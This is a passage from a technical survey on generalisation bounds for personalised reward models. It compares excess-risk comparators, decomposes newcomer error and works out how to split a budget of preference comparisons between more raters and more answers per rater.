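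If half the population likes longer replies and half likes shorter ones, every user-blind rule is wrong half the time. The best user-aware rule has an error rate of 0.122. Adding the estimation term of 0.055 gives a guaranteed error rate of at most 0.18. With 30 seen users, the estimation term is about 0.6, so the guarantee is worse than guessing. The guaranteed error rate drops below 0.5 at about 54 seen users.

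If all users prefer longer replies, the user-blind class does better. Its best rule is wrong 10% of the time and its guarantee is 0.16, compared with 0.18 for the user-aware class. The user-aware class does worse because three answers sometimes suggest the wrong preference, and there are no differences between users for it to learn.

Both guarantees are upper limits, so the class with the lower limit can still produce the worse model. Proposition 2 also uses the largest variance in the class, so the bound for a user-aware class doesn't fall just because some of its models lower V_b. A class that contains good personalised models usually contains bad ones too, and a bad one determines the variance used in the bound.

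### A version with Rademacher complexity

Proposition 4 removes that last defect, for a narrower class. The models are logistic regressions on a list of numbers made by placing the embeddings of the user, the prompt and the two replies end to end. (An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an object.) The embeddings have length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most B. With probability at least 1 − δ and g = ln(6/δ),

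$$L(\hat c)\le L(c^*)+\frac{2B}{\sqrt N}+3\sqrt{\frac{g}{2N}}+\frac{g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,gN\left(\frac{V_w}{m}+V_b\right)}}{3N}.$$

V_w and V_b are now the variances of the best model c* alone, and the embedding dimension doesn't appear. The first new term is the Rademacher complexity, with one random sign per user. The second accounts for using the observed dataset in place of averages over possible datasets.

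Most of the bound no longer depends on m. With B = 1, δ = 0.05 and the earlier variances, 1,000 users with ten comparisons each give 0.063 + 0.147 + 0.019 = 0.229. Unlimited comparisons from the same users would lower this to 0.226. The 2B/√N term does not depend on m because the proof bounds the complexity separately for every user's first answer, every user's second answer and so on, then averages these equal bounds.

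There is a more serious limit. If the embeddings only stand end to end, the model's prediction for a pair is σ of a sum,

$$a(\text{user})+b(\text{prompt})+s(y)+s'(y'),$$

where each part depends on one embedding. A different user changes the first part and nothing else, so the user adds the same shift to every pair. The model can represent someone who tends to pick whichever reply comes first on the screen. It can't represent Ana liking longer replies while Chloe likes shorter ones, because that requires the effect of length to depend on the user. And if the order of the replies shouldn't matter, swapping y and y′ must turn the probability p into 1 − p, which forces the shift a + b to be zero, and the user drops out altogether.

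To capture tastes, the model has to multiply user numbers by item numbers, as the reward-feature model does. The same proof would work for a logistic regression on all products of a user's numbers with the feature differences φ(y) − φ(y′), provided the vector of products has length at most 1. But the user numbers and the features would have to be known in advance, and finding them is most of the problem. Proposition 4 is best read as showing that the variance argument doesn't depend on covering numbers, though it doesn't cover the paper's architecture.

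### A bound that leaves out the users

*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a later bound for reward models that does not depend on the number of users. It is a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to models that make random choices. The analyst fixes a prior distribution before seeing the data, the learner moves to another distribution, and the penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The model draws random weights on several objectives, such as safety and helpfulness, based on the prompt, and random semantic features based on each reply. The reward depends on both the weights and the features.

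Write n for the total number of comparisons, which is Nm if N users give m each. The theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R\;\le\;\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{D+\ln\frac1\delta+\frac52\ln n+8}{2n-1}},$$

where R is the probability of ranking a new pair wrongly, R̂ is the average error on the training comparisons, and D adds up the divergences for all n of them. The theorem assumes that the n comparisons are independent draws from one distribution, and there is no user index anywhere. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and D = 0, the penalty is 0.041 whether 10,000 people answered once or one person answered 10,000 times. In Proposition 1, a single user gives a bound above 1 however often they answer, which is no guarantee at all.

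The bound also has a problem unrelated to who gave the answers. D is a sum over the training data, so dividing it by 2n − 1 leaves about κ/2, where κ is the average divergence per comparison, and collecting more data doesn't reduce that. The training error and the penalty can't both be small, although Liu, Xu and colleagues expect a large sample and a low training error to yield a tight bound. If the random features followed the prior, both replies' features would come from the same distribution, and the model would rank the pair wrongly at least half the time. Pinsker's inequality limits how far a given divergence can move a probability, so the actual training error is at least ½ − √(κ/2). The penalty is more than √(κ/2), so the two terms always add up to more than ½, and the bound can't guarantee a lower error rate than a coin flip.

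Their training data come from UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 annotations that GPT-4 produced. Because a single annotator made all of these comparisons, treating them as independent may be reasonable, but they contain no information about how much people differ.

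## What the oracle knows, and what the comparison leaves out

An excess-risk bound limits how much a fitted model's risk can exceed a comparator's, so a small excess risk means the model's risk is low only if the comparator's is too. The theorems for new users use comparators that have access to very different amounts of information about those users.

### One model, four comparators

Suppose 45% of users like longer replies, 45% like shorter ones and 10% like more formal ones. In 90% of comparisons, each user picks the kind of reply they like, and length and formality are unrelated. The learner has to choose one feature from a list for the whole population, and then a direction (more or less of it) for each user. Because it has too few raters, it chooses the number of sentences. The reply with more sentences is the longer one in 95% of pairs. Each new user answers three comparisons, and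 the learner gives them the direction that agrees with most of those answers. Its predictions for new users are wrong 21% of the time.

| Comparator | What it knows | Error rate | Excess risk of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best user-blind model | The best single rule for everybody | 0.46 | −0.25 |
| Fitted weights | The best feature, and three answers from each newcomer | 0.16 | 0.05 |
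| Oracle | The best feature, and each user's best direction | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| True preferences | Each user's probability of choosing either reply in any pair | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The same model is 25 percentage points better than one comparator and 11 points worse than another. The user-blind row is a little odd because the preferences for longer and shorter replies cancel out, so the best single rule is to pick the more formal reply, which suits only a tenth of the users.

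Using information about each user can make predictions worse. When all users have the same taste, a model that fits each user's direction to a few answers predicts worse than the best user-blind rule, as in the earlier example with 1,000 features. The oracle can't do worse than the user-blind model in this way, provided its class includes rules that treat all users alike.

### What it is worth to know the user

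Barreto and colleagues use a small game to show the difference between a user-blind choice and a user-aware one. A player picks one of two replies to a prompt, then meets a random user and scores a point if that user prefers the chosen reply. Write z for a user's probability of preferring the first reply. The best strategy is to pick whichever reply is more popular on average, which scores

$$\max\big(\mathbb E z,\;1-\mathbb E z\big).$$

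If the player meets the user before choosing, the best score rises to

$$\mathbb E\big[\max(z,\;1-z)\big].$$

Suppose 51% of users always prefer the first reply and 49% always prefer the second. A player who doesn't know which user is being served is right 51% of the time by always picking the first reply. Knowing the user raises this to 100%. If the player without that knowledge instead picks the first reply 51% of the time and the second 49% of the time, the errors are spread more evenly between the two groups, but accuracy falls to 50.02%.

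Users are rarely that consistent. Suppose half choose the first reply with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.2. The user-blind player picks the first reply for everyone and scores the average, 0.55. The other player, who knows each user's tastes, picks the first reply for one half and the second for the rest, and scores (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. That player still has an error of 0.15 because users sometimes choose against their own tastes.

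The gap between the two scores comes entirely from users who lean against the majority. If the first reply is the more popular one, the gap is

$$2\,\mathbb E\big[\max(\tfrac12-z,\;0)\big],$$

which gives 0.49 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. Users can differ a good deal without creating any gap. If half choose the first reply with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.6, both players always pick the first reply and both score 0.75. Under the logarithmic loss, knowing the user would still help here, lowering the risk from 0.562 to 0.499, because that loss also rewards accurate probabilities. So how much a user-aware comparator demands depends on the loss as well as on the population.

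How much users disagree in a dataset also depends on how people collected the data. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, Chen and colleagues used a model with a single prototype, which gives every user the same ideal point, and it beat the best earlier model. They suspect that such datasets contain little disagreement because the rubrics are strict and a small number of people supply much of the data.

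### The comparator in the theorem for newcomers

Chen and colleagues' bound for newcomers holds against the oracle, and the last step of their proof shows why.

Fix the oracle's matrices M* and Q*, and let $w_u^*$ be the weights with the lowest risk for user u. On any m answers from that user, the fitted weights do at least as well as $w_u^*$, because the fit minimises the loss on exactly those answers:

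$$\min_w\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\ell\big(y_j\Delta_j(w)\big)\;\le\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\ell\big(y_j\Delta_j(w_u^*)\big).$$

The user's best weights $w_u^*$ don't depend on which answers the user happened to give, so the expected value of the right-hand side is the user's risk with $w_u^*$ on a fresh comparison. Averaging over users gives the oracle's risk L*.

A guarantee against the oracle also covers the comparator with fitted weights. Write $L_{\text{best}}(M,Q)$ for the average risk when every user has their best weights under M and Q. No weights fitted to a few answers can have a lower risk than the best ones, and L* is the lowest value that $L_{\text{best}}$ can take, so for every M and Q

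$$L_{\text{new}}(M,Q)\;\ge\;L_{\text{best}}(M,Q)\;\ge\;L^*.$$

If a learner's risk is at most ε above L*, it is therefore at most ε above the risk of any shared parameters with fitted weights. The reverse doesn't hold, because in the population with three tastes, a learner could match the risk of the fitted-weights comparator and still have a risk 0.02 higher than the oracle's.

The oracle's shared parameters may also be a poor choice for a service that asks newcomers very few questions. Suppose 95% of users pick the first reply with probability 0.9, and 5% pick it with probability 0.2. With one prototype favouring each reply, the error is 10.5% for the oracle but 18.7% for a model that chooses each newcomer's prototype from a single answer. If both prototypes favoured the first reply, that model's error would be only 13.5%. A separate prototype for the minority reduces the oracle's error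 because the oracle always assigns users to the right prototype.

### Where the best model in the class fits in

Barreto and colleagues' Proposition 2 compares the learner with c*, the user-aware model with the lowest risk in the class. The information c* has depends on which models the analyst includes in the class. If every member of the population has free weights, c* can use the best weights for each person, so it is the oracle. If the model takes r answers as input and fits the weights from them, c* is limited to those answers, so it is the comparator with fitted weights. In the unrestricted table, which has one free entry for each user and pair, c* reproduces everyone's true preferences.

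The formula in Proposition 2 looks the same in all three cases, but the guarantees differ. When the fitting step is part of the model, the bound leaves out part of the error caused by having few answers, because c* has that error too. With the unrestricted table, the comparator is about as strong as possible, but the bound is vacuous.

Barreto and colleagues also build their user-aware class to contain every user-blind model, so the best user-aware model can't have a higher risk than the best user-blind one.

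### Four sources of error

Let $L_{\text{true}}$ be the risk of a predictor that knows everyone's true preferences. The risk of a fitted model on newcomers then splits into four parts, none of which can be negative:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{new}}(\hat M,\hat Q)={}&L_{\text{true}} && \text{noise in the answers}\\
&+\big[L^*-L_{\text{true}}\big] && \text{misfit of the class}\\
&+\big[L_{\text{best}}(\hat M,\hat Q)-L^*\big] && \text{learning the shared parameters}\\
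&+\big[L_{\text{new}}(\hat M,\hat Q)-L_{\text{best}}(\hat M,\hat Q)\big] && \text{learning the newcomer's weights.}
\end{aligned}$$

The sentence-counting model's error of 0.21 splits the same way. Slips account for 0.10. Misfit adds 0.04, because a class with only one feature can do no better than chance for the people who care about formality. Using the number of sentences in place of length adds another 0.04, and fitting each newcomer's direction to three answers adds the remaining 0.03.

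Chen and colleagues' theorem bounds the sum of the two learning errors. Since neither can be negative, it also bounds each one separately. The two errors correspond only roughly to the users term and the adaptation term, because having few answers per rater can also lead the learner to the wrong shared parameters. This happened in Baxter's problem, where one answer per user made two features look equally good.

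More raters or more answers from Dana wouldn't change the noise or the misfit, and the theorem doesn't specify how large either is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge one kind of misfit in their conclusion. A fixed set of prototypes doesn't generalise to a newcomer whose ideal point lies outside the prototypes' convex hull, the region covered by their weighted averages.

### Is the oracle strong enough?

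With one prototype, there are no user weights to choose, so the oracle is a user-blind model. In the game with a 51–49 split, it is right 51% of the time. A learner with enough data would have almost no excess risk, yet it would give 49% of users the wrong reply every time. Reducing the number of prototypes, K, tightens this bound, as it does for seen users, so a developer who chose K by minimising the bound would always choose one prototype.

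That choice can greatly affect accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained their ideal point model on summary comparisons relabelled so that a majority of annotators always prefers the longer summary and a minority always prefers the shorter. Accuracy for seen users was 61% with one prototype and 90% with two. A bound relative to the best one-prototype model would not include this difference.

The obvious remedy is to compare the learner with the true preferences instead. The bound would then have to include the misfit, and the analyst can't measure the misfit without knowing how noisy people's answers are. Ordinary data don't show this, because when a user answers each pair only once, a wrong prediction may be due to a slip by the user or a limitation of the model.

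Asking people the same question twice helps a little. In the population with three tastes, two independent answers to the same pair agree 82% of the time. We'd see that rate if everyone picked their preferred reply 90% of the time, with noise of 0.10, or if people were certain about 64% of pairs and tossed a coin for the rest, with noise of 0.18. The noise can't exceed the oracle's error of 0.14, so the analyst learns only that the misfit is between 0 and 0.04. People may also remember their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), a benchmark of personalised preference learning, finds that datasets differ both in how much users disagree with one another and in how consistent each user is.

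*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) can use a stronger comparator because it assumes no misfit. In its model, every user's reward is a weighted sum of shared features, and the class contains the true features and weights. Regret is the true reward of a user's best response minus the true reward of the response that the learned scores rank first. Slips don't directly add to regret, since regret compares rewards, not answers.

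Kang also assumes that every user's best response beats all the others by at least a fixed margin. Once the learned scores are all within half that margin of the truth, the ranking picks the best response and the regret is exactly zero. If the users' weights are also varied enough to reveal every feature that can change someone's best response, a greedy learner's total regret stays bounded however long it runs.

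The fixed gap is a strong requirement. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user who picks the first reply 51% of the time scores it only 0.04 higher than the second, compared with 2.2 for a user who picks it 90% of the time. Kang's theorems also assume a finite set of users who keep coming back, so they give no guarantee for someone like Dana.

The oracle inside the class is the right comparator for two ways of training the same class of models, because noise and misfit are the same for both. A developer deciding how many prototypes or features to use instead needs the error rate on people who gave no training data, which includes all four parts of the error.

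### Matching proportions instead of people

All these comparators assume that the aim is to predict what a particular person will choose. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, aim instead to match the proportions of opinion in a population, without knowing who gave which answer. Their model is an ensemble, which here means k reward functions with weights that sum to one. For each pair of replies, the functions that rank the first reply higher should have a total weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer it. Let p* be that share and p̂ that total weight. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

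$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat p-p^*)^2\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

where the average is over prompts and pairs of replies.

In the 51–49 game, two opposed reward functions with weights 0.51 and 0.49 are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide which reply Dana should get. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing people several views, using a stated preference to select one of the functions, or sampling a function according to its weight. In the population with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, where 55% of all answers favour the first reply, sampling satisfies the first group 54% of the time and the second 47%. Always giving the first reply would satisfy them 90% and 20% of the time. Sampling is worse on average, 50.5% against 55%, but much better for the second group.

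Halpern and colleagues leave out identities partly because fine-grained groups may not have enough data for reliable training. They also worry that extreme personalisation could create echo chambers, which is one reason they prefer a small ensemble. They prove that on the order of 1/ε reward functions are enough for a calibration error of ε.

Many different populations can produce the same pooled proportions, so Halpern and colleagues settle for any ensemble that fits those proportions.

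The proportions are themselves uncertain, because only a few people judge each pair. With n annotators per pair, the expected squared error on the data is the true calibration error plus

$$C=\frac{\mathbb E\big[p^*(1-p^*)\big]}{n}.$$

For a 55–45 split, C is 0.062 with four annotators and 0.025 with ten. With four annotators, a perfectly calibrated ensemble would appear to have an error of 0.062, and a single reward function that always ranked the majority's choice higher would appear to have an error of 0.264. Halpern and colleagues use four datasets that average 3.5 to 10 annotators per pair, and in the one with ten, the annotators were models. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four reward functions were already better calibrated than any single reward function with a fixed ranking could be.

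Halpern and colleagues call C irreducible, and it is the same for every ensemble, so it doesn't affect which one scores best. An analyst can also estimate it from any pairs with at least two annotators. If a share p of a pair's n annotators preferred the first reply, then p(1 − p)/(n − 1), averaged over pairs, has expected value C. This is easier than estimating how often a person slips, because a second annotator is a fresh draw from the population, while a person who answers the same question twice may remember the first answer.

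Halpern and colleagues also bound the gap between the error on the data and its expected value, uniformly over all ensembles of size k. The bound shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs. Its constants are large, as in the earlier bounds. With linear rewards on a ten-dimensional representation, two reward functions and 100,000 pairs, the bound is above 0.41. By comparison, an ensemble that splits its weight evenly between two opposed functions has a calibration error of at most 0.25 without using any data.

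The number of annotators doesn't appear in that limit, because the theorem assumes a fresh random draw of annotators for every pair. It doesn't cover a dataset in which the same 30 people judge all 100,000 pairs.

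## How to divide a budget between users and comparisons per user

A developer with money for 10,000 comparisons can ask 10,000 people one question each, or 100 people 100 questions each. Barreto and colleagues note that their variance bound is smallest with one comparison per user, but acknowledge that recruiting so many raters may not be feasible. Chen and colleagues conclude that each user must answer about K comparisons, where K is the number of prototypes, so the two results give the developer conflicting advice.

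Part of the conflict arises because the bounds apply to different users. The variance bound covers the whole population, so for a fixed budget it favours sampling more people. Chen and colleagues get their K from a bound for people already in the data, whose weights must be estimated from their own answers. For a fixed budget, that bound is smallest with few users, because each extra user adds more weights to fit. In their bound for newcomers, the part that comes from the raters depends only on N, so, like the variance bound, it is smallest with one comparison per rater.

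The variance bound limits how far a model's training loss can stray from its true loss, but it doesn't guarantee that the training data is enough to distinguish a good personalised model from a bad one. If recruiting users costs nothing, the best way to spend the budget on a pooled model, which treats all users alike, is to collect one comparison from each user. But a personalised model trained on that data may learn nothing about how users differ.

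### What one answer per person cannot show

Suppose users compare a single pair of replies. In one possible population, everyone picks at random. In another, half the people always pick the first reply and half always pick the second. An oracle that knows each user's preferences is wrong half the time in the random population and never in the divided one. But if each person answers only once, both populations produce an even split, so data from even a million users can't show which population they came from.

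Two answers per person can distinguish the random population from the divided one. A person's two answers agree half the time in the random population and always agree in the divided one. In the random population, the chance that five people all repeat their first answer is 1 in 32.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version. Define a user's lean as the probability of picking the first reply minus the probability of picking the second. Let μ be the average lean, τ the variance of the lean from user to user, and α the share of responses in which the person has no preference but the form forces a choice, which they model as a fair coin flip. Single answers reveal μ and nothing more. Any α and τ that satisfy

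$$0\le\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad 0\le\tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

fit the data equally well. An even split could therefore come from people who choose at random (τ = 0), from a permanently divided population (τ = 1), or from people who don't care (α = 1). If two populations have the same μ, any test based on single answers must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

Asking each user the same question twice lets us estimate τ, the covariance between the two answers when they are coded as +1 and −1. Equivalently, τ/2 is how often two different people disagree minus how often one person disagrees with themselves. In the toy population of people who pick their preferred length 90% of the time, those rates are 50% and 18%, so τ is 0.64. Because τ is zero both for people who choose at random and for people who don't care, the form needs a "no preference" button to tell them apart.

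The guarantees for finite samples require large samples. Asking 877 people twice and another 3,506 once is enough to estimate τ to within 0.2 with 95% confidence. This covers only one pair of replies, and each further pair needs its own answers because the model assumes no link between pairs. The model also assumes that the second answer is a fresh draw. Saravanan and colleagues envisage a dataset where most people answer once and a smaller group answers twice. Such a dataset can show whether personalisation is worth attempting, but the single answers won't train the personalised part.

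Two answers per user can also be too few to tell two populations apart. Suppose that in one population, 80% of users pick the first reply with probability 0.6 and the other 20% pick it with probability 0.1. In a second population, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.9. Both populations pick the first reply half the time overall, and in both, a user's two answers agree 58% of the time. We need a third answer from each user to see a difference, since 17.3% of users pick the first reply all three times in the first population and 19.7% do in the second.

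Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first reply's average reward is 0.12 lower than the second's in the original population and 0.12 higher in the mirror image. One or two answers per user therefore can't show which reply has the higher average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that nobody can learn the average reward from single anonymous answers, a limit that Siththaranjan and colleagues had already observed.

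According to the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues found a related problem in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Binary comparisons alone can be insufficient when groups differ and the data don't record who belongs to which group. The survey cites this as a reason to collect ternary or otherwise richer feedback. For example, each person could rank three replies, which yields three linked comparisons.

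### How many answers it takes to train the shared parameters

A model with shared features links answers about different pairs, so a user's second question needn't repeat the first. In the earlier example, the analyst has to choose between length and formality, and every user judges by length. One answer per user can't settle the choice. With two answers on different pairs, the analyst can check whether each user contradicts themselves by picking more of a feature once and less of it the other time. Half the users contradict themselves on formality, but only 18% do on length, because of slips. With twenty users, there is about a 98% chance that the analyst will count fewer contradictions for length than for formality.

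*Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) turns this kind of count into a general method. In its main setting, k linear features of a D-dimensional input determine every answer. Each user has a plane in the space of those features that separates inputs given one answer from inputs given the other, and users answer without error. Some plane will fit any k + 1 answers in general position, whatever the features are, so those answers contain no information about the features. With k + 2 answers, there may be no plane that fits. The learner picks the features that leave the fewest users without a fitting plane. The paper proves that k + 2 answers per user are enough for this method, and that k + 1 are not enough for any method without further assumptions about the data.

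Their planes can lie anywhere in feature space, but in a preference model the plane must pass through the origin, because swapping the two replies must reverse the prediction. This removes one free parameter, so the threshold should be k + 1. For a single feature, that gives two answers, as in the toy example.

The number of users is another matter. Leaving out constants, the theorem asks for

$$N\sim Dk^2\left(\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k+2}$$

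users to bring the error down to ε. With D = 100, k = 5 and ε = 0.1, this is about 9 trillion people with seven answers each. If each person instead gives about k ln(1/ε)/ε² answers, or 1,150, the sufficient number falls to about Dk²/ε⁴, or 25 million, and that version allows for slips. These are upper bounds, so seven answers each might work with far fewer people. But Aliakbarpour and colleagues have no proof of it.

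Even with the right features, fitting a new user's plane takes about k/ε² answers, or 500 in this example. A rater can contribute to the features with far fewer answers than it takes to predict that rater well.

The threshold is higher when users share a distance matrix M but have separate ideal points in D dimensions. Canal and colleagues' bound requires about D comparisons per user. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) shows that if the items are in general position, D or fewer comparisons per user reveal nothing about M, even with infinitely many users.

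The proof fits in a few lines. Suppose again that users can report the difference Δ between the two squared distances exactly. An answer about items $x_l$ and $x_r$ then satisfies

$$(x_l-x_r)^\top v_i=\Delta-\big(x_l^\top M x_l-x_r^\top M x_r\big),$$

where $v_i$ holds the D numbers specific to user i. Replace M by any other valid matrix. The right-hand side changes, but user i has at most D such equations and D free numbers in $v_i$. In general position, the item differences on the left are linearly independent, so some new $v_i$ solves them all. The same works for every other user. Each matrix is therefore consistent with all the data, and real users, who only name the nearer item, reveal less than this.

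With exact answers, each user reveals something about M only from answer D + 1 onwards. Each extra person therefore adds D answers to the total needed, so learning M would take the fewest answers if one person answered all the questions. The variance bound implies the opposite. This result depends on the assumption that everyone shares exactly the same M, which means there is no variation in M between users to sample.

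The result assumes nothing about where ideal points lie. A user modelled as a mixture of K prototypes has only K − 1 free numbers, so the same count suggests that a user starts to inform the shared parameters at about K answers. This is a plausible but heuristic reading of "about K per user". Because prototype weights can't be negative, they can't absorb every change in the shared parameters, so some users might be informative with fewer answers.

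Wang and colleagues also found that fewer comparisons per user can be enough to learn M if the items fall into categories, each in a subspace of only q dimensions, and each user compares items within one category. Only q of the numbers in $v_i$ then affect a user's answers, so the user becomes informative after q + 1 answers. The learner finds the distance within each subspace and combines these distances to recover M. In two dimensions, for example, comparing items along the length axis gives one diagonal entry of M, comparing items along the formality axis gives the other, and comparing items along the diagonal between them shows how the two features interact. Each subspace supplies q(q + 1)/2 equations for the D(D + 1)/2 entries of M, so with D = 100 and q = 5 there must be at least 337 categories. They also proved recovery guarantees for noisy binary answers and tested the method on synthetic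 data.

### Whether more answers can replace more users

Once each user gives enough answers to be informative, a developer may still need more users rather than more answers from the same ones. Both 2025 bounds for new users contain a term that depends only on the number of users, N, so extra answers don't reduce it. Whether that term reflects a real limit on accuracy depends on whether one set of shared parameters suits everyone.

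Suppose 51% of people judge replies only by length and 49% only by formality. Nobody slips, and the model has room for one feature. With length, it guesses for the 49% and has an error of 24.5%. With formality the error is 25.5%. Which feature is better depends on which group is larger, and to find that out the learner has to count people. For the majority in the sample to match the majority in the population with 95% probability, the sample needs

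$$N\approx\frac{1.645^2\times 0.51\times 0.49}{0.01^2}\approx 6{,}800$$

users. Asking each of them a thousand questions changes nothing, because their tastes are already clear.

The wrong choice loses only one percentage point here. If the shares were 60% and 40%, it would lose ten points, but about 65 users would be enough. In general, ruling out a loss of ε takes a number of users proportional to 1/ε², which matches the 1/√N rate in the bounds. This argument does not produce the D² that multiplies the 1/N under the square root in Chen and colleagues' theorem, so the example supports including a term in N, but not one nearly so large.

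If the model has two features, one set of features suits everybody. The proportion of each kind of user then no longer matters, and the training sample only has to include some users of each kind. If one person in a hundred cares about formality, a random sample of 299 users will include at least one such person with 95% probability.

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, work out what happens in this case. They assume that the true features belong to the learner's class, that every user's answers follow from those features and that user's own weights, and that everyone sees inputs from the same distribution. For a candidate set of features h, let $d_{\text{seen}}(h)$ be the extra risk, averaged over the seen users, when each has their best weights on h instead of the true features. Let $d_{\text{new}}(h)$ be the extra risk for whichever possible newcomer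 suffers most. The seen users are diverse with constants ν and ε₀ if

$$d_{\text{new}}(h)\le\frac{d_{\text{seen}}(h)}{\nu}+\varepsilon_0\qquad\text{for every } h \text{ in the class.}$$

The task diversity condition requires that any set of features that would predict a new user's preferences poorly also measurably increases prediction error for the users in the data.

The condition changes what the learner has to estimate. $d_{\text{seen}}$ concerns a fixed group of people, so all Nm answers are independent evidence about it, as in the bounds for seen users. Diversity carries the result over to newcomers, and the proof never has to estimate an average over the population. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess risk for a newcomer with r answers is at most

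$$\frac1\nu\left(\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{features}}}{Nm}}+\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{weights}}}{m}}\right)+\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{weights}}}{r}}+\varepsilon_0,$$

where each C measures the size of a class. There is no term in N alone.

Their theorem for logistic regression covers a simple preference model. Let the input be the difference between the representations of two replies. The Bradley–Terry model with k linear features is then a logistic regression, and if m is at least of order D + ln N and r at least of order k, the excess risk is at most of order

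$$\frac{1}{\tilde\nu}\left(\sqrt{\frac{Dk^2}{Nm}}+\sqrt{\frac km}\right)+\sqrt{\frac kr}.$$

Here ν̃ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $w_iw_i^\top$, where $w_i$ holds the weights of seen user i. It measures how much the seen users care about the feature, or combination of features, that they care about least. Suppose every $w_i$ has norm 1. If half the users care only about length and half only about formality, ν̃ is 0.5. With a 90–10 split it is 0.1, which makes the bracketed part of the bound contribute five times as much. If nobody in the data cares about formality, ν̃ is zero and the bound is infinite. With k features, ν̃ is at most 1/k, so the factor 1/ν̃ is at least k.

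The variance bound, by comparison, has a term in Nm that stays the same however the developer divides a fixed budget, and a term √(k/m) that shrinks as m grows. This bound is therefore smallest with as few users as diversity allows, each answering as many questions as possible.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, remove the term in m as well. They use squared loss, so in their setting a user reports the strength of a preference as a number, with normally distributed noise of variance η². For k linear features, and averaged over newcomers, the excess risk is at most of order

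$$\eta^2\left(\frac{kD\ln(\kappa m)}{c\,Nm}+\frac{k+\ln(1/\delta)}{r}\right).$$

The number c is large if the pairs shown to seen users cover every direction in which a newcomer's pairs vary. The number κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the inputs in any direction. The theorem requires N to be at least 2k, m to be well above D, and the seen users' weights to spread evenly over all k features. It also requires that newcomers' weights not favour one direction too strongly, though dropping that condition makes the bound at most k times larger. Under these conditions, doubling the answers per user helps as much as doubling the users, apart from the logarithm.

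Du and colleagues explain why the earlier theory lacked this. Maurer and colleagues' example of single-input tasks shows that the rate in N can't be improved if the only link between users is that they come from the same population. A better rate needs a further link between the people in the data and the people outside it. Here, they all use the same k features, and at least one person in the data uses each feature.

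Whether real users satisfy this condition is an empirical question, and an analyst can't calculate ν from the data in advance because it depends on the true features. The requirement that m be at least of order D is also severe. With thousands of dimensions, a budget of 10,000 comparisons would meet it for only a handful of users, who are unlikely to be diverse. The theorems show that a term in N alone isn't inevitable, but they don't show that a developer with a small budget should prefer few users.

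The learner can also remove that term by waiting for Dana's m answers and refitting everything, features included, on all N + 1 people, instead of fixing the shared parameters before she arrives. This doesn't require one set of features to suit everybody. Because Dana is a random draw from the same population as the others, her expected error equals the expected average error over the whole group. For a fixed group, the error shrinks as Nm and m grow, and the best features for that group do at least as well for it on average as the population's best features. Her expected excess risk relative to the oracle therefore has no term in N alone.

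In the population split 51–49 between length and formality, suppose two seen users and Dana have each answered enough comparisons to make their tastes clear. The refitted model uses the feature that most of the three prefer. Dana is in that majority 75% of the time because her own preference counts towards it. A learner that chose a feature before seeing her answers would suit her 51% of the time, even if it knew the population shares exactly.

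Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. With about k ln(1/ε)/ε² answers per person, the learner needs on the order of D users, or about 100 in the earlier example, compared with 25 million for a learner that must fix its features in advance. However, it must keep all the training data and refit the model for each newcomer, who has to answer as many questions as a rater did. Few services could do that with a large reward model, though they might refit a small part of it.

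### Dividing 10,000 comparisons

Most developers will train shared parameters once and then freeze them. When Barreto and colleagues apply their bound to that case, "one comparison per user" means one scored answer in addition to the r answers that set each rater's weights.

This example uses r = 30, V_w = 0.10, V_b = 0.02 and δ = 0.05. With one scored answer, each rater gives 31 answers, so 10,000 comparisons cover 322 raters, and the variance bound rises from 0.0095 to about 0.056. This calculation and the table below are illustrations that don't come from Barreto and colleagues. Both apply their bound for a single model and keep the two variances fixed. The table's last column gives the probability that a random sample of raters includes nobody with a taste that 1% of the population shares.

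| Scored answers per rater | Raters | Bound on the gap | Chance of missing a 1% taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 322 | 0.056 | 4% |
| 5 | 285 | 0.037 | 6% |
| 10 | 250 | 0.035 | 8% |
| 30 | 166 | 0.040 | 19% |
| 100 | 76 | 0.064 | 47% |

One scored answer is no longer the best choice. Having paid for 30 answers to learn a rater's weights, the developer would waste most of that money by scoring the model only once. If each rater costs r answers before scoring begins, the variance of the training loss for a fixed budget is proportional to

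$$(r+m)\left(\frac{V_w}{m}+V_b\right),$$

which is smallest at m = √(rV_w/V_b), or about 12 here. Survey statisticians use the same rule when reaching a village costs more than interviewing one more household in it. The full bound is smallest at about 10, because it has a further term that depends only on the number of raters. If recruiting a rater costs as much as 20 comparisons, r + 20 takes the place of r and the rule gives 16.

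A developer could also fit a rater's weights to 30 of the 31 answers, score the one left out, and repeat this for each answer. The rater's average loss then varies no more than the loss on a single scored answer would, so the bound of 0.056 still holds for 322 raters, and the actual gap is probably smaller. This takes more computation.

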